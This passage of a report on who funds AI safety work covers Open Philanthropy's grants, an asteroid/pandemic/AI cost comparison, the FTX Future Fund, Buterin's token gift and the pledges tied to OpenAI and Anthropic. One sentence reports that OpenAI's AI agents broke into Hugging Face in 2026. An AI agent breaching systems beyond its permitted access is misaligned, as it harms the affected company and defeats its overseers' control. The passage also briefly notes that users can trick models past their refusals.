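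The test therefore favoured the cause with the less reliable numbers. Astronomers can count asteroids and check their estimates against new surveys, whereas the case for AI depends on a large guess about importance. The three questions include no rule for how far to discount a guess, so a donor who heavily discounts anything that nobody can measure could apply the same test and fund the telescope.

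### The price of a billionth

Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives a numerical example of such a comparison. MacAskill helped originate effective altruism, and the argument comes from the circle of thinkers around these donors. Open Philanthropy did not base its grants on the paper, which appeared years after the couple began funding AI work.

The paper prices three ways of making human extinction less likely this century. The first is a search for any remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. The authors put the chance that one hits in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. They assume a 1% chance that the impact would kill everyone, and that advance warning would reduce this danger by a twentieth. Multiplying the three gives the benefit of the search:

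$$\frac{1}{150{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{300{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The same figure, 1 in 300 billion, stands in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, by the Oxford institute that published it.

For pandemics, the authors start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that chance by 1%, an absolute reduction of 1 in 2.2 million. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000.

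These can be compared by the cost of lowering the probability of extinction by one billionth. The asteroid search lowers that probability by only one three-hundredth of a billionth, so a full billionth would cost 300 times $1.2 billion, or $360 billion. The health spending lowers it by about 455 billionths and the AI spending by 10,000 billionths.

| Spending | Cost | Cut in risk this century | Cost per billionth |
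|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the last 10-kilometre asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | $360 billion |
| Strengthening health systems | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | $550 million |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |

By this estimate, health systems are about 650 times better value than the asteroid search, and AI is about 5,500 times better value than health systems. The asteroid price is purely theoretical, because the total risk of extinction from these asteroids is less than one in ten billion. NASA thinks it has already found them all, so the $1.2 billion would mostly go towards confirming that.

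Earlier asteroid work looks like far better value. NASA's first big survey had cost $71 million by 2012, and on the paper's assumptions it cost about $200 million per billionth of risk removed, which is better than the paper's figure for health systems. Asteroid work became poor value because astronomers had already finished the cheap and important part.

Several of the inputs are guesses. The frequency of impacts is based on astronomy, but the 1% chance of extinction and the one-twentieth reduction are assumptions. The pandemic risk is an average from two of the three methods in a study whose estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The lowest estimate would reduce the 650 to 1 ratio to 24 to 1, and the highest, which the authors consider flawed, would raise it to nearly 290,000 to 1.

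Both AI inputs are the authors' own judgement. They deliberately chose a low figure of 0.1%, well below the median of 5% from a survey of 352 AI researchers. They cite no study to support their claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, and acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI safety work. Even if this estimate were 1,000 times too high, AI would still beat health systems. But the spending could also increase the risk, because money meant for AI safety can speed up the development of AI, whereas searching for asteroids does not make an impact more likely.

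The calculation also covers only extinction. It leaves out the many people better health systems would save from ordinary diseases, and Sentinel's intended search for asteroids that could destroy a city, so the 650 to 1 ratio does not measure Sentinel's full value. Greaves and MacAskill list the B612 Foundation among the groups that could use substantially more money.

The number of people who will live in the future does not affect the ranking of the three options, because all three protect the same future, but it does affect how they compare with malaria nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. On the paper's main estimate, that a trillion trillion people are still to come, even the asteroid search saves the equivalent of 300,000 lives per $100. On its most restricted estimate, 100 trillion people, only AI does better than nets, at 100 lives per $100, while health systems save 0.02 and the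 asteroid search 0.00003.

A donor who cares only about the eight billion people alive today can use the same figures. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, $1 billion spent on preventing it saves 80,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. But if the chance of catastrophe is the researchers' 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $250 per life, which is less than nets cost even without counting future generations. For such a donor, the choice depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce the risk, and there is little evidence on either.

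### OpenAI and the board seat

The couple's AI giving began in 2015 with $1 million for the Future of Life Institute, which added it to Elon Musk's money for its first research competition. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. That was about a third of the $90 million OpenAI says it raised from donors other than Musk.

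OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership and the influence it would bring than on what the money would buy.

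Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a few leading AI companies would matter far more than any group that worked only on safety, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most important. It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's plan to spread AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might be too dangerous to publish, but it believed that OpenAI had moved closer to its view.

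The organisation compares causes in writing, but it explained this grant in little detail. It said it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on why the sum was so much larger than its other AI grants. It gave no estimate of how much the $30 million might reduce the risk.

Some people in effective altruism later accused Open Philanthropy of buying a seat on OpenAI's board and helping to build a dangerous company. An anonymous contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, answered that young organisations normally offer seats to their major backers, and that Sam Altman had made a friendly invitation with no pressure to accept. The discussion also includes a claim that Karnofsky used the seat to make the other leaders spend time on safety and governance, and an admission that one director's effect is hard to show, but anonymous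 recollections are weak evidence either way.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while the grant was still running. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director that year and in November 2023 voted with three others to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. If the grant was meant to secure lasting influence over OpenAI, it failed. Whether it did harm depends on whether it sped up OpenAI's growth. Microsoft later invested billions, so the $30 million probably made little difference to the company's eventual size.

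### From a side project to 200 grants a year

The available figures for the couple's AI giving are not directly comparable, because some cover one recipient and others a whole programme.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 million | Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | $30 million | OpenAI, over three years |
| 2019 | $250,000 | First grant to the training programme now called MATS |
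| 2020 | Under $30 million a year | All AI risk work |
| 2021 | $9.4 million | Redwood Research, four grants |
| 2022 | $10.7 million | Redwood Research, over 18 months |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only, more than 200 grants |

The 2024 and 2025 totals leave out policy work and training, such as the Horizon fellowships for technology specialists in government. They may also include some money from other donors.

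MATS is an example of the early grants. In 2019 it was a side project of students connected with Stanford, who thought software engineers needed a summer course in AI safety. The first class had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent staff. It now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Berger counts it among his organisation's best early grants, though he chose the example after seeing how it turned out. He also discloses that his wife took a job there in December 2025.

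Technical giving more than tripled in 2025 because the staff decided that the field was now limited by money and talent rather than by a shortage of useful lines of research. Better AI models had made safety experiments easier to run, so there was more useful work to fund. They also raised the pay available to people who could do that work, and Berger writes that some of those he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

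He warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, because his staff might do more good by helping to start new organisations than by enlarging existing ones. By September they had launched Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects.

Redwood Research is a non-profit that tries to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. Open Philanthropy called it a new institution when it made the four grants in 2021. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which brings the total, with the earlier sums in the table, to about $56 million. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.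 An independent team with the right skills was available partly because this funder had supported Redwood since 2021.

Few other donors give on this scale, and they often fund the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of FAR.AI, another AI safety laboratory.

### How much of the giving goes to AI

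Moskovitz and Tuna have given more money to global health than to AI or any other cause. They have given the Malaria Consortium $308 million, about ten times the OpenAI grant. Evidence Action, which provides deworming treatment and clean water, has received $206 million, and Helen Keller Intl $103 million, mostly for vitamin A supplements. Coefficient Giving estimates that its health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. It also funds campaigns for farm animal welfare and for more home building in American cities. In 2025, roughly 15% of the money it directed went to technical AI safety.

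The published totals count different things. Forbes India credited the couple with more than $4 billion in gifts by late 2025, including over $600 million in their latest fiscal year. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* also reports over $4 billion, but that figure covers money from all donors that the organisation has helped to direct since 2012. The two totals are close because nearly all the couple's grants go through the organisation and, until recently, few other donors used it.

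Causeartist's directory entry *Coefficient Giving* lists a later total of over $5 billion since 2014. The extra billion is about what the organisation directed in 2025, its biggest year so far. More than $200 million of the 2025 money came from other donors, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google's Larry Page. Crediting the whole $5 billion to Moskovitz and Tuna would therefore overstate their giving, and adding the two totals would count most of the money twice.

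Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more already in the foundation. He and Tuna say they want to give away the vast majority of it as quickly as they can.

This record fits Tuna's stated motive fairly well. She regards the fortune as an accident and feels a spiritual duty to give it away rationally. That often means passing over causes she cares about personally, such as breast cancer research, because they already have plenty of money. A taste for science fiction does not explain the $308 million for malaria, though it might explain a gift to OpenAI.

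### Family ties and Anthropic shares

Critics of the AI grants also say that the people who gave the money were too close to the people who received it. Open Philanthropy disclosed the first of these ties itself. When it made the OpenAI grant, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in identifying OpenAI as a leading laboratory. That judgement turned out to be right, but if Open Philanthropy wanted an outside opinion, it should have asked people who did not work for OpenAI.

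The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest, and now works at Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million round that year, which Tallinn led. He therefore owned part of a leading AI company while his and Tuna's money paid for research on AI companies and for lobbying on the rules those companies would have to follow.

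Tuna replies that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. She told Forbes India that any "significant financial return" would go back into philanthropy, and that the move would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes India reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, and estimated the Anthropic stake at $500 million in November 2025. The stake is probably worth far more now if the vehicle has kept it. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

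The transfer answers the charge of personal enrichment, but part of the conflict of interest remains because Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. The shares were also an ordinary private holding for about four years between the investment and the transfer.

The timing and terms of the gifts are better evidence in the couple's favour. They began funding AI risk research six years before they owned any shares in Anthropic, and their $30 million to OpenAI was a gift that gave them no shares. A wish to profit from AI does not easily explain either decision. Unconscious bias is harder to rule out in their later policy grants. Tuna compares AI with nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents that more thoughtful rules could have prevented. A donor worried about AI could sincerely believe this,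 but the view would suit an investor equally well.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its own investments. It sometimes buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies because some useful safety work happens inside businesses. It will now normally pass any such shares directly to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. This is a better safeguard than the non-profit vehicle, because a malaria charity has no influence over AI policy. But the rule covers only shares that Coefficient Giving receives in future, so it does not apply to the Anthropic stake, which was Moskovitz's own investment.

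AI safety funding still depends more broadly on AI wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI valuations, so a crash in those valuations could also cut the budgets of people who study AI companies. Stan argues similarly, about the money Berger expects from new AI fortunes, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

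OpenAI itself chose Redwood to investigate it, presumably knowing who funded Redwood. A suspicious reader could still object that this funder has family and financial ties to Anthropic, whose main rival is OpenAI. Independent reporters are also hard to find. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the ties between Karnofsky, the Amodeis and Open Philanthropy, and discloses in the same paragraph that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

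## Cryptocurrency fortunes: the FTX Future Fund and Vitalik Buterin's gift

Until 2021 Open Philanthropy was the only very large funder of work on existential risk. Cryptocurrency then produced two more in less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX in 2019, set up a fund with the aim of giving away as much as $1 billion in 2022. It closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt with billions of dollars in customer deposits missing. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute joke tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The institute, which had funded its first AI grants with $10 million from Elon Musk, had raised only $482,000 the year before Buterin's gift.

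### How the Future Fund gave its money

In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund said it would distribute at least $100 million that year. It listed safe AI, catastrophic biological risks and better institutions among its interests, and it particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Bankman-Fried was the main funder of its parent foundation, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists five people who ran the fund, including Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill.

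Within four months the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It used three channels.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting, through outside grantmakers | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million |
| Chosen by the fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million |

The FTX Future Fund was unusual in its use of regranting. It reasoned that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, so it gave part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets of their own. It began with about 20 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how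 well they chose, and rewarded them if it later backed a project they had found.

Jaan Tallinn's recommenders read one another's notes before he gives any money, but a Future Fund regrantor could act alone. The fund also kept most regrantors' names private. Supporters said a public list would bring regrantors many requests and flattery, and let applicants shop around for the one person willing to fund a bad idea. The secrecy also made favouritism harder for outsiders to detect.

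Despite this delegation, the staff directly chose who received more than half of the money. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted about 4% of them. It judged that the call went somewhat worse than expected.

AI received the most grants, 76, but only $20 million, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes and $34 million for projects to build up effective altruism. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, many of them small sums for individuals and new groups. The $20 million was still more than Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes that year.

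By September 2022 the Future Fund had committed about $160 million. The EA Forum lists the fund's total grants as around $100 million, and the difference may partly reflect money it promised but never paid. No full account of the fund's payments seems to be public.

### Bankman-Fried's reasons

Bankman-Fried said he had become rich to give the money away. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met MacAskill, who argued that a talented person could do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating the salary than by working for a charity. Effective altruists call this earning to give. He joined the trading firm Jane Street and, by his own account, gave away about half of what he earned there. He was then unknown outside his circle, so this early giving is the best evidence that he meant it.

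His approach to risk was stranger. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast in March 2022, he considered a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the existing one. With some caveats, he was willing to take the bet and to consider taking it repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten bets the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51 to the tenth power, about one in 840. A donor who thinks this way about money will keep risking everything, because the small chance of an enormous gain raises the expected value even when ruin is likely.

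Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 showed how he had applied similar reasoning to customers' deposits. FTX had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of their money. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated him, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his moral theory, in which only the total amount of good mattered. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but his own public remarks about risk make her account easier to believe. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and he received 25 years in prison.

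Other evidence suggests that reputation was a motive. Days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper of Vox published messages in which she asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed that a lot of it had been, and said that such talk was partly how people built reputations. He later said that he had meant the gestures companies make to look responsible, and that he did care about causes such as malaria and pandemics. Ellison also testified that he had swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota Corolla because the Corolla was better for his image. In a 2023 lawsuit, the lawyers for FTX's bankrupt estate claimed that the foundation had served little purpose except to raise its founders' standing, though they were trying to recover money and so had reason to belittle the grants.

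Political access is the best-documented motive attributed to Bankman-Fried. Prosecutors said he and his colleagues had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations before the 2022 elections. One colleague, Nishad Singh, testified that Alameda's money had funded donations made in his name. Ellison said Bankman-Fried thought fairly small sums could buy a lot of influence. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried had wanted great political power. Some of the donations supported candidates who promised to prevent pandemics, but Bankman-Fried was also lobbying for a law on cryptocurrency exchanges that would have directly affected FTX.

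These motives don't exclude one another. Someone who believed he would spend money better than anyone else could seek influence and a good reputation to help his causes, then lie to protect both. Bankman-Fried's early donations make it unlikely that he invented the whole philosophy for publicity, but they don't show that he was still mainly concerned with doing good by 2022.

### What happened to the grantees

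The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised funding.

The damage extended beyond the Future Fund to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that was expecting $5 million from a separate foundation run by the Bankman-Fried family. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica had received the first instalment in February and that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. ProPublica later decided to return the money.

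Recipients could also lose money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before bankruptcy if the company got nothing of similar value in return. A gift almost always qualifies, so a charity that had accepted the money in good faith, and perhaps spent it, could still face a claim.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruist charities, agreed to pay about $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023 the estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco concerning $6.5 million in payments.

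FTX's estate recovered far more from the company's own investment in AI than from these claims. Bankman-Fried's companies had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The sale helped the estate promise most customers more than their accounts were worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy, though many would have been better off keeping their cryptocurrency.

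### Turning Shiba Inu tokens into money

Buterin gave away tokens that the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him without asking. They had sent him half of the supply so that they could use his name in their marketing. By May 2021 his holding was worth billions of dollars at the quoted price, and he expected the bubble to burst.

*Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI, policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) describes how Buterin accessed the tokens. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a very long number, can spend what is in it. Buterin had split his key into two 78-digit numbers that had to be added together, so a thief who found one would learn nothing useful. One was on paper in his backpack and the other was in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read it out.

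Buterin sold some tokens for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He destroyed most of what remained, writing at the time that he did not want that kind of power. He also made large gifts of tokens to the Future of Life Institute and to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund.

He expected the institute to get only $10 million to $25 million for its share. The quoted price of a token applies to the next small sale, and a large sale drives it down. Many new tokens trade in automated pools, which hold some of the token and some ether and keep the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds $T$ tokens and $E$ of ether, someone who sells $s$ tokens receives:

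$$E \times \frac{s}{T+s}$$

Suppose the pool holds $20 million of the token and $20 million of ether. A seller with tokens quoted at $665 million would receive about $19.4 million, because no sale can remove more ether than the pool contains. Fortune (2021) reported similar doubts about the Indian gift. Its organiser, Sandeep Nailwal, promised nervous token holders that he would act responsibly.

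The institute raised far more than Buterin expected because the market for Shiba Inu grew. Binance, a large exchange, began trading the token that May and Coinbase followed in September, which brought in many more buyers. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show $670.5 million in gifts for 2021, nearly all from Buterin, and a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If the loss was mostly on his tokens, they brought in roughly $540 million. Buterin puts the figure at about $500 million.

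The institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022. After both losses, just under $400 million of the $665 million was left for it to spend or pass on.

### What the institute did with it

| Year | Total spending | Grants to other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $13.4 million |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $372.7 million |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.2 million |
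| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million |

Most of the 2022 money probably went into an endowment. In its accounts, the Future of Life Institute doesn't name the charities that received the $372.7 million. But it had only $5.1 million of its own at the end of 2024, and it spent nine times as much the next year with little fundraising. According to its *Finances* page, funds "functioning as an endowment" covered the difference, and these include part of Buterin's gift. The simplest explanation is that the institute moved the money to related organisations, which now pay it back gradually. The public can therefore see what the institute spends each year but can't easily see how much is left.

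Some of the early spending supported academic work, as Musk's programme had. In July 2021 the institute announced $25 million for research on existential risk, including fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students working on AI safety. The charity data site Intellispect also lists $3.25 million in 2021 for Improve the News, a project that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had founded to help readers find the truth. The Future Society received money for advocacy that year.

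Campaigning has since become more prominent in the institute's work. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, called it an $8 million blitz, but the institute's own announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), gave $8 million as the maximum. The advertisements included praise for the hands that built America and references to jobs, families and children, but little about extinction, the danger the institute was founded to address.

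Grants still made up 58% of spending in 2025, and media and outreach only 13%, although grants can pay for advocacy too. The institute also continues to do research, including an 18-month joint project on how AI affects other global risks, such as biological and cyber threats (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

### Buterin's reasons and his objection

Buterin says he chose the institute because it showed him a plan covering every major existential risk, along with work for peace and better public knowledge. When he destroyed the other tokens in 2021, he similarly wrote that he would give a remaining share to a charity that, like the Indian fund, tried to prevent large-scale loss of life, but with a longer-term outlook. The forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto Meme Coins* says that effective altruists had encouraged him to sell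 and donate, but its author had no connection with anyone involved.

The gift arguably cost him little, since he had never wanted the tokens and did not think anyone could sell them for much. It is therefore weaker evidence of how much he cared about extinction than a gift from his savings would be, though he could have tried to sell the tokens for himself.

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute, after raising concerns with it privately several times. He said it had turned to cultural and political action, a very different approach from the one he had supported. According to him, the institute replied that AI was advancing fast and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

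Buterin worried mainly that well-funded political campaigns could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. His example was biological weapons. The institute wanted AI models and DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests, but users can trick or retrain a model. He feared that governments would then ban openly available AI and eventually help one trusted company dominate the world. He also noted that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, although those agencies can be a source of the danger.

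He prefers technology that helps people defend themselves, and has committed about $40 million to secure hardware and other systems. This approach avoids giving anyone new powers, but secure computers would not by themselves stop a company from building a dangerous AI. Despite his criticism of the institute, he praised its research on preventing concentrations of power and its declaration on "pro-human" AI, which had supporters across the political spectrum.

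Buterin can't redirect the money, because the gift had no conditions and he has no role at the institute. The institute had campaigned before he gave, notably against autonomous weapons, so he might have expected some political activity. But he thought he was giving perhaps $25 million, and a donor who expected to give $500 million would probably have asked more questions.

### What funders and grantees changed

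The Future Fund's grantees suffered because their donor had paid only part of what he promised and might not have owned the rest. Buterin's gift arrived in full, so the group that received it, which had spent $469,000 in 2020, could run national campaigns five years later whether or not he approved. Because the field had so few funders, both events affected many people who had never dealt with either donor. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much more selective it had to be now that less money was available. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants.

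Effective Ventures decided to break itself up, and its projects began to form separate organisations, which would make legal trouble for one less likely to threaten the others. Manifund, a new grantmaking site, revived regranting in 2023 but published the names of its regrantors and their grants.

Diversifying funding has been harder, despite Tallinn's matching pledges and Open Philanthropy's search for partners. The Future of Life Institute accepts no money from AI companies, including Musk's, and says it wants a wider range of supporters. According to an earlier version of its *Finances* page, individual and new donors gave it $85,000 in 2024, about half a per cent of its spending that year.

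## Money from the AI companies: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders

The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies, but those companies are becoming the largest prospective source of funds for everyone else who studies AI's dangers. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, had assets of $167 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing. By comparison, Coefficient Giving directed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025. Charities have received very little of the new money so far, and most of it is still in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that safety researchers are supposed to examine.

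### A charity with a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations from Elon Musk and others, and for several years it tried to free its business from the charity's control. Under an agreement with regulators in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept its authority over it. The foundation appoints the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Its stake was not a donation in the ordinary sense, because the charity already controlled the business and kept the 26% when investors gained larger rights to the profits.

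Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, and nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He once did safety research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

Published values of the stake differ mainly because OpenAI's value keeps changing. The common figure of $130 billion dates from October 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. Olson still called it the current value a year later. The foundation's tax return valued its shares at $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025, which implies a company worth about $540 billion. It also listed rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares, for a total of $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, said that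 this made the foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University. The highest published estimates, around $260 billion, imply a company worth $1 trillion and assume that the foundation still owns 26% of it, although selling new shares to investors normally reduces existing shareholders' percentages.

The foundation cannot yet spend these sums because OpenAI's shares have no public market. The company plans to list them in 2027.

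### What the foundation has promised and paid

When OpenAI restructured, it said the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", its name for making AI models safer and preparing society for the harm they might do. It gave no timetable. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the following year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026) and added jobs, the economy and children's mental health to its list of subjects. In June it still promised the $25 billion only "in the years ahead".

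| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | $7.6 million | Various, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling very capable AI |
| 2025, whole year | $41 million | Almost entirely $40.5 million for 208 community organisations |
| April 2026 | $100 million | First grants for life sciences |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million | First grants for AI resilience |
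| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community, arts and local news organisations |

The 2026 announcements in the table total at least $280 million. They are promises, and the tax return showing what the foundation paid in 2026 may not appear until late 2027.

The resilience money covers more than AI risk research. In a statement relayed by Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), Sam Altman listed protection against biological and cyber threats, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the programme also prepares for natural epidemics. Even so, $130 million is not far below what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in all of 2025, so this one announcement made the foundation one of the field's major funders.

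The October grants went to groups that help people find housing or disability benefits, to arts organisations and to local newspapers. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that recipients may choose any AI tool or none. That condition counters the suspicion that the grants are a way to win customers, though a charity that uses OpenAI's money to experiment with AI may well start with ChatGPT.

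The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the 5% rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to distribute roughly $8 billion a year from its $167 billion in assets. It has promised $1 billion for its first year of large-scale giving, about 0.6% of its assets. A new organisation cannot sensibly give away $8 billion in its first year, and most of the foundation's wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell. But no law will require it to give faster once OpenAI is listed.

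### Four promises at Anthropic

Headlines about Anthropic often combine four promises that different people made on different terms. Share values in the table use the offering price of $83 unless noted otherwise.

| Promise | Size | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 80% of the seven founders' equity, $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, nearly 850 million shares, about $71 billion | Anthropic |
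| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion, by TechCrunch's estimate at around $95 a share | Each employee |
| Company match | More than 550 million shares reserved, about $46 billion | Follows the employee's gift |

Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share donated by newer staff. About half of its 5,300 employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises a TechCrunch calculation that adds up the last three rows, valued at about $95 a share, the price soon after the listing. The calculation excludes the founders' $112 billion.

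The four rows add up to about 18% of the company. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's statement, in the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), that about 20% of its shares will serve the "public good".

The value of the Public Benefit Fund can change quickly with Anthropic's valuation. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* calculated that the fund's 5% of the company was worth $48 billion at the May 2026 valuation, and Olson said the same 5% would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached $2 trillion.

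Anthropic may also add two percentage points to the fund's stake each time the share price rises by another 50% of the offering price. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, at which the fund would hold 7% of the company, worth about $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would therefore more than double the money available for good works, while a 50% fall would halve it.

### What binds the donors

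Anthropic's founders have not published a list of recipients or a deadline for their pledge. Such pledges are normally not enforceable, and nothing the founders have published suggests that a charity could sue them for the money. News reports differ on whether the pledge covers 80% of their equity or 80% of their wealth. The two are nearly the same while the founders own little except Anthropic shares, but they would differ if a founder sold some shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere.

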